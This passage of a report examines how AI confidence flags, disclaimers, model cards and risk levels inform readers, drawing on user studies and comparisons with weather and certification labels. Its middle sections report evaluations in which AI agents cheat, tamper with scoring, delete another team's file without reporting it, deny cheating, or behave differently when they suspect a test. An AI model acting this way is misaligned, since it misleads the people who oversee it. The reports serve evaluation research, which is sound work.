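Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (88.6%, against 82.7% without shading) and when it was wrong (57.3%, against 51.7%). The shading therefore raised trust in general without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers may have taken the lack of shading on most words as a sign that they were correct. But a token probability doesn't measure whether a statement is true, and an error can easily consist of very likely words. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, and others called it "visual noise".

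The rise in agreement is an isolated finding and may be due to chance. The researchers compared three displays with the plain version on ten measures, so one or two significant differences would be likely even if the displays had no effect. The finding also conflicts with Bo and colleagues' experiment in the last section, in which highlighting uncertain words made people less likely to follow bad advice on logic questions.

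The evidence on checking is more consistent. People who saw scores for each step followed links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, while people who saw no scores did so on 56% and 34%. Those who saw scores also reported relying more on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere, much like the cautious reader who used to check 50 answers and now checks 20.

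However, the people who saw step scores seem to have cut back mainly on unnecessary checks. They searched the web for an estimated 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while the rates for people who saw no scores didn't differ significantly. Good flags should work this way, but the step scores didn't lead to more correct answers, and neither did any other display.

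The researchers offer two explanations. First, they deliberately left the scores as current models produce them, which are often overconfident, and several participants noticed. One wrote that the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers". Second, the answers were hard to check. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right. Better scores might have helped, but perhaps not by much when answers are this hard to check.

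### What does "85% confident" mean?

The figure may also mean something different to the reader than to the developer. For *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta interviewed eight American chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

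Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but the differences can affect which mistakes people look for. Suppose a chatbot's answers are right 85% of the time when it states 85% confidence. Someone who reads the figure correctly expects about one in seven of those answers to be wrong. Someone who thinks 85% of each answer is accurate expects small mistakes in every answer, and someone who thinks the system has already checked the answer might not look for mistakes.

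Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug gave five times the correct starting dose. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), a link to sources, or sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

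People rated answers as slightly more accurate when the indicator showed high confidence than when it showed low confidence, at 3.77 against 3.62 on a 5-point scale. The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers was just as small. The type of indicator made little difference, and people who saw one often rated the answer no differently from people who saw none. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, but correctness had a very large one.

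The effect unsurprisingly disappeared, because people don't need a confidence label on an answer they know is wrong. People who ask a chatbot about a drug dose may never find out whether the answer was wrong, so the first ratings are closer to real use. Even there, the label moved ratings by only 0.15 points, and a change that small is unlikely to send many people to their pharmacist. But participants saw a single screenshot of a question they hadn't asked, and they didn't have to act on the answer. Someone who saw confidence labels every day could compare them with the results and might learn how far to trust them.

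In the researchers' survey of 1,000 AI users, 79% nonetheless thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident in its health advice. But asking the AI to rate its confidence was among the least common ways to check an answer. Most people looked for other sources, which is probably wiser at present.

Explaining the uncertainty may not help much either. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty did not change their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI.

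Without marks, readers have to guess which parts of an answer are doubtful. Participants in *U-Lens* (2026) found this difficult in long answers. Highly specific details often made them suspicious, which is reasonable given how often chatbots invent details. When they knew little about a topic, they tended to doubt the whole answer instead of particular points. Readers who know little about a topic would benefit most from accurate marks, but they are also the least able to notice when the marks are wrong.

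### A warning written for one answer

A warning can describe what may be wrong with an answer, not just how likely it is to be wrong. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) tested this with a chatbot that answered questions from an American history textbook. Eighteen people each answered 18 questions. A third of the chatbot's answers were right, a third contained subtle errors or biased wording, and a third were plainly false. Participants saw no warning, the usual "ChatGPT can make mistakes" line, or a warning about the specific problem in the answer.

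| Share who answered correctly | AI answer right | Subtle error | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| "ChatGPT can make mistakes" | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Specific warning | 100% | 89% | 81% |

The specific warnings worked best without making people reject right answers, and people who saw them also trusted the system most. But each group had only six people, so one or two careful participants could account for much of the difference. The small groups also make the reported significance test (p = 0.006) hard to rely on, especially if it treated each person's answers as independent. The general disclaimer also seemed to help here, unlike in the experiment with medical students.

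One participant asked why a system that could warn about a mistake couldn't provide the right answer, and another said, "I just want the correct answer." If software can tell that a date contradicts the textbook, it should correct the date. Flags make more sense when the system can detect uncertainty but can't resolve it, for example when its repeated answers disagree and no reliable source is available, or when the question has no settled answer.

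Flags also work better when a person can easily settle the doubt. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an early experiment, people used AI search to choose between products. One answer gave a doubtful figure for cargo space. Few people questioned the figure when it was unmarked, but more asked a follow-up question when a colour showed that the system was unsure of it. The mark pointed to one number that they could quickly look up. People enjoyed the search less with marks, however. They rated it 4.2 out of 5 without marks, 3.9 when only doubtful figures had a colour, and 3.7 when reliable ones did too. A company that judged the feature by customer satisfaction might drop it.

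### When flags beat the disclaimer

Our reader finds eight of the 10 errors only if she checks all 20 flagged answers and recognises every mistake. Suppose she misunderstands the flags and checks only 10 of those answers, which contain four errors on average. If the subject is so difficult that she recognises only half of the errors, she finds two. She would find one by checking 20 answers at random with the same skill, so the advantage of the flags shrinks from six errors to one. A cautious reader with no flags who checked 50 answers at random with the same skill would find two or three.

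Answer-by-answer warnings are therefore better than a uniform one only if the flags tend to fall on wrong answers, readers know what the flags mean, and checking can show whether an answer is right. A weakness in one of these can cancel out the others. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people who saw step scores directed their searches better but still didn't answer more questions correctly. The cargo-space experiment met all three conditions, because the mark was on the number that needed checking, its meaning was clear, and the fact was easy to look up.

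Flags that work on average can still fail for some people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) considers AI systems that help lenders and courts predict who will default or reoffend. Such a system could show a yellow flag whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold, which turns a graded measure back into a yes-or-no label. Groups about whom there is little data, such as borrowers with short credit histories, would get the flag more often. Confidence figures that are well calibrated for the whole population can also be wrong for a particular group. The paper argues that flagging a doubtful prediction is still legally safer in Britain than withholding it, but does not settle whether flags improve decisions.

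Developers can measure how many errors their flags cover, but they need tests with readers to learn how people respond to the flags. Microsoft recommends first-person hedges like the ones Kim and colleagues tested, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, so designers should try them with the system's actual users. A useful test would count how many wrong answers people accept and how many right ones they reject, with the flags and with the plain disclaimer.

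## What do model cards and risk levels tell the people who read them?

Besides the disclaimers and confidence figures that appear next to an AI's answers, developers publish documents about the model itself, covering its intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. These documents have far more room than a label, and many of their readers are engineers, regulators or journalists. But most of the documents contain little about risk, and the most important ones often reduce hundreds of results to a statement of whether the model has reached a certain risk level.

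### What a model card was for

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short document that accompanies a trained model. The idea came from nutrition labels on food and datasheets for electronic parts. *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) lists the nine original sections. They cover what the model is and what it is for, which groups and conditions might affect its performance, how the developer trained and tested it and on what data, the results, and any ethical concerns or warnings.

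An important part of the proposal was to report results separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide a failure. Suppose a face-recognition system is right 95% of the time overall but only 80% of the time for a group that makes up a tenth of the people tested. It is then right about 97% of the time for everyone else, and a buyer who sees only the 95% figure wouldn't know that the system works much worse for one group.

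Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to help developers compare models and help policymakers work out what questions to ask. Critics worry that the format suits these readers better than the people a model affects. For example, someone whose loan application a model rejects will probably never see that model's card.

Companies that turn a trained model into a chatbot add filters, monitoring and rules about who may use it. Developers therefore began to publish *system cards*, which cover the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and the leading companies now release them with their major models. A short passage in a system card can summarise a lot of evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, based its contribution to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview with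 an Anthropic employee and its own earlier research. Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

### Cards with nothing under "risks"

Most model cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues used software to search the 32,111 cards that were on the site in October 2022 for keywords that indicate each section. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations, an often-quoted figure, while about 74% had one on training. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a section on limitations.

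Fewer than half of the 74,970 models on the site had a card. About 7% of all the models had a limitations section, compared with 17.4% of those with cards. The higher figure is probably a fairer measure of what users encounter, because models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Other researchers have since made their own counts. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, searched the cards on the site in July 2024 for a wider range of terms, including bias, misuse and safety. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool that turns each card into a standard list of fields and covered only models with more than 100 downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) covers a small sample of popular models.

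| Source | What it examined | Share with the content |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | 17.4% (limitations) |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards, 2024 | 14% (any section related to risk) |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, 2026 | 16.7% (limitations), 9.8% (safety risks) |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards, 2026 | 12 of 18 (intended use, limitations, risks or misuse) |

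These figures don't form a trend, because the researchers counted different things. But Rao and colleagues applied their own method to the 2022 cards and got 17.3%, so the share probably fell slightly by 2024 as the number of cards grew fourteenfold.

The counts also make the cards look better than they are. Of the 64,116 cards in which Rao and colleagues found a risk section, 52,983 still had the template's placeholder text instead of details. Only 9,668, or about 2% of all cards, described any actual risk, and many of those had copied their text from another card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found something similar in a sample of 100 cards, which often mentioned limitations and safety tests but rarely described them in depth.

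A missing section on risks is hard to interpret, like a missing cancer warning in California. The model could be harmless, or the developer might not have tested it, but most likely nobody filled in the form. Even a completed section may not help much. Among the top 100 models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as that the model was "not intended for production". Some disclaimers were more specific and warned against using a model for medical diagnosis. But a developer can put a general disclaimer on any model, and it protects the developer whether or not it informs the reader, just as cancer warnings protect companies that fear lawsuits.

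Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards lead to more downloads. They wrote detailed cards, about 600 words long, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately, which suggests that people notice cards. The rise doesn't show that cards help people choose more suitable models, because a card that describes a model's weaknesses accurately should sometimes put people off.

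### From many results to one level

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates the danger from a model's hacking ability as "High" or "Critical", according to SiliconANGLE. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can create working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out a whole attack on a tough target given only a high-level goal. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced numbered AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

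A company assigns a level by running many tests, asking experts to interpret the results and deciding whether the model meets the level's definition. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, and GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model rated Critical. Irregular, an outside company that tested both models, gives a more detailed picture in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Share of challenges solved | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
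|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The change of level reflects a real jump, but a reader who knows only the levels can't tell that the newer model still failed every elite challenge. The difficulty categories are rough too, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones.

A company uses a model's risk level to decide when to add safeguards, and everyone else uses it to judge how dangerous the model is. Adding safeguards is a yes-or-no decision, so it needs a cut-off, and it helps to set that cut-off before the company is under pressure to release a finished product. OpenAI announced that models rated Critical require stronger safeguards during development and before release, according to OODA Loop. OpenAI reported that in tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused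 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also put stricter limits on accounts it considered high-risk.

A cut-off that works well for triggering safeguards can be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Suppose that strong safeguards work, and that leaving a dangerous model without them is 20 times as bad as adding them to a harmless one. The company should then add them whenever it thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. If it puts the chance at 10%, it would be right to announce that the model has reached the risk level, but a reader who took this to mean that the model was dangerous would be wrong nine times in ten.

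Companies sometimes act on this kind of doubt. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and only later stated that the model had them. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the safeguards of its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Both companies explained their uncertainty, but the explanation is easily lost when other people repeat the level, as happened with IARC's cancer groups.

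### What "met" left out

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

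This is a sensible way to trigger precautions, because a company that waited to observe the speed-up might act too late, but it is less useful as information. People who hear only that Anthropic met the threshold may think AI has already caused the speed-up, while those who read the whole sentence may conclude that no such speed-up has happened yet. Neither group learns how large the speed-up is or how sure the company is.

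METR had published much of this missing information five days earlier. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind that conclusion.

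| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Speed of progress on a combined benchmark score, compared with the earlier period | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Result when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the speed-up due to AI | About 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

There is already evidence of a speed-up, but it could be anything from slight to nearly threefold. A company could be above or below a factor of two depending on whether it counts the whole speed-up or only AI's part. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier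 work, but still considers the main finding significant.

Anthropic's previous public statement shows how much a cut-off can hide. In August, the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version, which METR could read, was just below two. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

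"Not yet by a factor of 2" was true by Anthropic's estimate, but it would also have been true of a speed-up of 1.1, so readers of the public report could not tell how close the decision was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold by then.

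METR also had to leave out most of the evidence its assessors had found most informative, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove confidential information, and it removed this evidence on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could at least tell readers that evidence was missing and which of its conclusions depended on it.

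News reports then shortened the finding further. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the company as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That fairly summarizes the best estimate, but it gives no range and doesn't mention the kind of task.

### Results with costs and conditions

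Safety results can come as quantities instead of levels. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests in which AI models tried to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building and securing the network, and had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

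| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

OpenAI rates both Astra models Critical, and both succeeded in every completed run, so neither the rating nor the success rate distinguishes them. But the newer model took about a third of the time and cost about two-fifths as much, which matters to anyone estimating how many people could afford such an attack. A perfect record can also look more certain than it is, because a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

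The test conditions matter as much as the numbers. The AI Security Institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test therefore does not show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

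Constantin's article included the median figures and most of these conditions, but its headline used the fastest run, which cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median time. A reader who saw only the headline would have a precise number but a misleading idea of the typical attack.

The security company Gray Swan also publishes graded results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in which an agent could, for example, tamper with the scoring or cross a boundary it shouldn't. One agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, and did not report it. Among 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8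 Flash.

A notice that "AI agents may cheat" would be true of both models, although one cheated almost 80 times as often as the other. A cut-off would help, but it would still lose a lot of information. If Gray Swan labelled only the models that cheated in more than 10% of runs, neither Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) nor GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated a tenth as often, would have a label.

### What a single rate hides

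Gray Swan's rate is an average over its scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon could have got 8.0% by cheating every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest, or by cheating in about one of every 12 runs of each scenario. In the first case, a company that never gives its agents tasks like those two would face little risk. The rate also counts every kind of cheating equally and covers only scenarios that Gray Swan designed, so it isn't the chance that an agent will cheat on a particular customer's task.

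Small rates can depend on very few runs. If each scenario ran five times, 0.8% would be one run in 125. The scenarios seem to have had several variants, so the number of runs is probably larger, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) could still be due to one or two runs.

The tracker also lists how often a single attempt to get forbidden help with chemical weapons succeeds, which for GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4%. Even at that low rate, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 51%). Real attempts aren't independent, and the company might close the account first, so 51% is only an illustration.

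Different tests of "cheating" also measure different things. AISI uses hacking exercises and counts any action that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. In 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and GPT-5.5 11.4%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Those differences are small enough to be chance, and we can't compare the figures with Gray Swan's. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that stricter instructions alone cut the cheating rate on a set of hacking tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%.

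A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to guess what a test by the evaluator Apollo Research was measuring, and was completely wrong in about 70% of these samples. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the published rate of misbehavior is too low. If it guesses wrongly, the rate could be too high or too low, so readers can't correct it by adding a fixed margin. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges in its limitations section that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

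Asking the model doesn't solve the problem. The AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

### Do expert readers make the same mistakes?

Expert readers can check the evidence behind a risk level in ways that a shopper can't. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was "very low". METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Someone who read only "very low" would not have known that the report's argument was weak.

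Readers who aren't evaluators can do this too. On the forum LessWrong, wunan relayed a thread that picked out details from a system card. The model had scored near the maximum on every test of its ability to do AI research, and the heaviest users of AI at the company reported that it typically doubled their output. wunan suspected that these users were exaggerating, because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. A risk level alone would not have included the details they were discussing.

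The finding that people don't look beyond a label probably applies less to specialists. Habituation may also be a smaller problem for them, since a regulator reads a system card occasionally and with a purpose. It may still affect engineers who browse hundreds of Hugging Face cards, many with identical text.

Other mistakes probably do carry over, because doctors have made them in their own field. Many doctors misread the pregnancy letters as a scale of danger, and young people got less treatment after the boxed warning on antidepressants. These doctors couldn't tell from their expertise alone how a regulator had built its categories or how large the risk was. A regulator who reads "Critical" without seeing the tests behind it is in much the same position.

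Thresholds may influence AI developers as they do food sellers. Cereal makers in Chile reduced sugar to just below the legal limit, and AI developers also have reasons to stay on the lenient side of a threshold, or to say they are. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" isn't evidence that it did either deliberately, but outside reviewers are most useful when a result is that close.

Journalists may understand the full result, but they have to fit it into a headline, and most people will see only that. If they choose the fastest run or the best estimate, they can mislead thousands of readers, whereas a shopper who misreads a label affects her own purchases.

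Nobody seems to have tested most of this directly. Crisan and colleagues studied how interactive model cards affect understanding and trust, and Liang and colleagues measured downloads, but neither tested what people conclude from a risk level. An experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell one group of policy officials and journalists only that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both "Critical", and give another group the times, costs and test conditions as well. They could then ask both groups which model makes an attack cheaper and whether the public version could do the same.

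## When is a yes-or-no warning the better choice?

An AI company deciding whether to add safeguards only needs to know whether a model is above or below the cut-off. Many people who read warnings also face a single choice between two options. For them, a yes-or-no warning can be as good as an exact figure, and sometimes better.

Suppose a precaution costs £10 and prevents a loss of £1,000. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. A yes-or-no label with a 1% threshold is then all the reader needs, because she would take the precaution whether the chance was 3% or 60%. But costs and losses differ between people, so the label works this well only for readers whose ratio of cost to loss is about 1%.

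Some groups of readers would all accept about the same level of risk, so a yes-or-no warning can suit them. Patients who take nitrates for chest pain must not take sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, because the combination can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Almost any chance of dying is worse than going without sildenafil, so "do not take with nitrates" is enough, and a percentage might tempt someone to take the risk. Parents of a child with a severe peanut allergy are in a similar position. But people with mild allergies would accept more risk, so a warning designed for severe allergies leads them to give up food they could have eaten.

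Coarse warnings also suit people who have very little time. Many Chrome users clicked through connection warnings in under two seconds, which is too little time to weigh probabilities. Even experts sometimes prefer a simple answer. At a 2013 conference, Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers told atmospheric scientists that 61 models of a storm's track were no help to him, adding, "We need less data and more decision-level information."

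Finally, some readers misunderstand numbers. On average, the heart patients who read exact percentages still greatly overestimated the risk of side effects. If a figure confuses people that much, clear advice may serve them better.

### A test on icy roads

Weather forecasts allow a direct test, because researchers can calculate the best decision and compare it with what people do. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, had students play the manager of a road maintenance company. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. On each of 120 winter nights, players could salt the roads for $1,000 or do nothing and risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was worth it when the chance of freezing was at least 17% (1,000 ÷ 6,000). Players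 who did well earned real money.

Everyone saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. Others got yes-or-no advice from a computer that applied the 17% rule, though they weren't told the rule.

| What players saw | Average loss per night compared with the best decisions | Trust (1 to 5) | Failed to salt at 17–23% risk | Salted needlessly at 10–16% risk |
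|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | $330 | 2.14 | 51% | 30% |
| Forecast and advice | $293 | 2.21 | 51% | 22% |
| Forecast and percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 65% | 10% |
| Forecast and days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 | 54% | 21% |

Advice alone was not significantly better than the plain forecast, although following it every night would have produced the best decisions. Players who saw probabilities did better and trusted the forecasts more. But one finding favours coarse warnings, because players who saw the percentage salted least often when the risk was just high enough to justify it, perhaps because 20% sounds unlikely.

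These results come from the players who started with accurate forecasts. The format made no significant difference for those who started with less accurate ones. The players were also students who made the same decision repeatedly and learned the result each time, which people facing hurricanes rarely get to do.

### Why people stopped following good advice

The advice failed largely because of false alarms. In a typical run of 60 nights, the computer recommended salting on 42, and the roads froze on only 17 of those. Salting on all 42 cost $42,000, while not salting at all would have cost $102,000 in penalties. The advice was good, but it looked wrong on 60% of the nights it recommended salting, and players followed it for an average of three nights before giving up. They seem to have taken "salting is recommended" as a prediction of ice, when it meant only that salting was worth the money.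 In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the rule to some players and its long-run benefits to others, but neither explanation significantly improved decisions or trust.

Adding probabilities to warnings may help more than warning less often. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied false alarms with a similar game, in which the right threshold was 20%. The thesis reports that raising the computer's threshold to 30% did not significantly improve decisions, trust or the rate at which players followed the advice. Players who saw the chance of freezing along with the advice did better, losing an average of $71 a night compared with the best decisions, while those who saw only the advice lost $130. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which used a similar game, also found that combining recommendations with probabilities captured most of the benefits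 of each.

Outside the laboratory, false alarms may lead to deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* estimates that a false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher goes with 12–29% more expected deaths from tornadoes. This association doesn't prove that people ignored warnings because of earlier false alarms. People may be more patient with hurricane warnings, since most of those who had evacuated unnecessarily said in surveys that they would leave again.

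The choice of threshold matters for tornado warnings too. The US National Weather Service draws a polygon on a map and warns everyone inside it, although the chance of a tornado varies within the polygon. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2024) compared the plain polygon with maps that also gave probabilities. When the edge of the polygon marked a 10% chance, people made equally good sheltering decisions overall with either map, though those given probabilities decided better where the chance was high and worse where it was low. When the edge marked about 30%, people given probabilities did better overall. A yes-or-no warning can therefore match a detailed one, but only with a well-chosen threshold. Probabilities also helped people understand the danger better and trust the warnings more, while colour-coding caused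 misunderstandings.

### Inside or outside the hurricane cone

People also misread the edge of another American weather map, the "cone of uncertainty", which widens along a hurricane's forecast path. The National Hurricane Center builds the cone from circles around the storm's expected positions, each large enough to have contained the storm's centre in two-thirds of forecasts over the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the circle for five days ahead has a radius of 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres). The centre should fall outside any one circle about a third of the time, and the wind and flooding can reach far beyond the centre.

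Many people treat the hurricane forecast cone as a map of the damage. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty"*, Evans, Broad and colleagues surveyed 2,847 Florida residents online. They found that 48% thought areas outside the cone were not predicted to be damaged, and the same share thought the cone showed every possible path of the storm's centre. Only 18% answered all four questions correctly. The respondents were younger and better educated than Floridians overall, but those with more education did not give better answers.

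The cone is a good summary of where the storm's centre may go, but residents want to know whether their own home is in danger. The browser lock misled people in the same way. A coarse label needs to be about what readers are deciding.

In 2026 the Center added inland storm alerts to the standard map. According to Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas*, the new version helped people find areas under a "watch", where dangerous conditions are possible, but not areas under the more urgent "warning". It did not change their sense of risk or their plans. The Center is also trying out a cone meant to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. Its edge would be a safer guide to the storm's path, but people could still mistake it for the limit of the damage. Data journalists interviewed for *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty*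 (2026) suggested instead showing the chance of hurricane-force winds in each region, which is closer to what residents need.

### When companies can refuse a grade

So far, this report has assumed that the same items carry a label whether it is coarse or exact. Blackwell's result, that the exact figure is always at least as useful, also depends on this assumption. But many seals and certificates are voluntary, and a company with a mediocre product may refuse to have it graded. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that buyers can then learn more from a pass-or-fail grade than from exact scores, because more companies agree to be graded.

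Suppose that products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100 and each company knows its own score. Getting a product certified costs a company as much as it would gain if buyers rated the product 40 points higher. If the certificate shows the exact score, a company whose product scores 70 is left with 30 after the cost of certification. If it doesn't apply, buyers assume its product is average for those without a certificate, which is 40. Only companies with scores above 80 apply.

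Now suppose the certifier reports only whether a product scores above 50. Buyers assume that certified products average 75 and uncertified ones 25. The certificate is worth 50 points, more than it costs, so every company that can pass applies. Buyers know less about the best products but much more about the middling ones.

| Scheme | Companies that apply | Buyers' mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
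| No certificate | None | 833 |
| Exact score | Above 80 | 427 |
| Pass or fail, pass mark 50 | Above 50 | 208 |
| Pass above 40, exact score above 80 | Above 40 | 107 |

The best scheme here is a mixture, like a school that gives most students a plain diploma but names its top graduates. The advantage of pass-or-fail over exact scores also depends on the cost of certification. If it were less than about 31 points, so many companies would apply for exact scores that buyers would learn more from those.

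Real labels fit the theory. Of the 174 voluntary environmental labels Harbaugh and Rasmusen examined, only five had exact grades or more than a few levels. All five of the compulsory labels they found were fine-grained or exact. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. But five compulsory labels is a small sample, and a voluntary label may be simple for other reasons, such as attracting shoppers.

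The theory gives a good reason for coarse safety seals but not for coarse cancer warnings, because the law can require a company to print the exact risk. The theory may apply to AI developers when they can choose whether outsiders test their models. A company with a middling model might accept a test with a pass mark but refuse one with a published score.

The model also assumes that quality is fixed, but in practice companies respond to a cut-off. Improving a product from 48 to 51 raises buyers' estimate of it by 50 points, but improving it further to 95 doesn't raise their estimate at all. A company could also let a product slip from 95 to 51 without losing its certificate. Products therefore tend to bunch just on the favourable side of a threshold, as Chile's cereals did. The improvements are real, but buyers who still assume a certified product scores 75 will overestimate its quality.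 More levels would reduce this problem by giving companies smaller and more frequent rewards for improvement.

### Is more information the cure?

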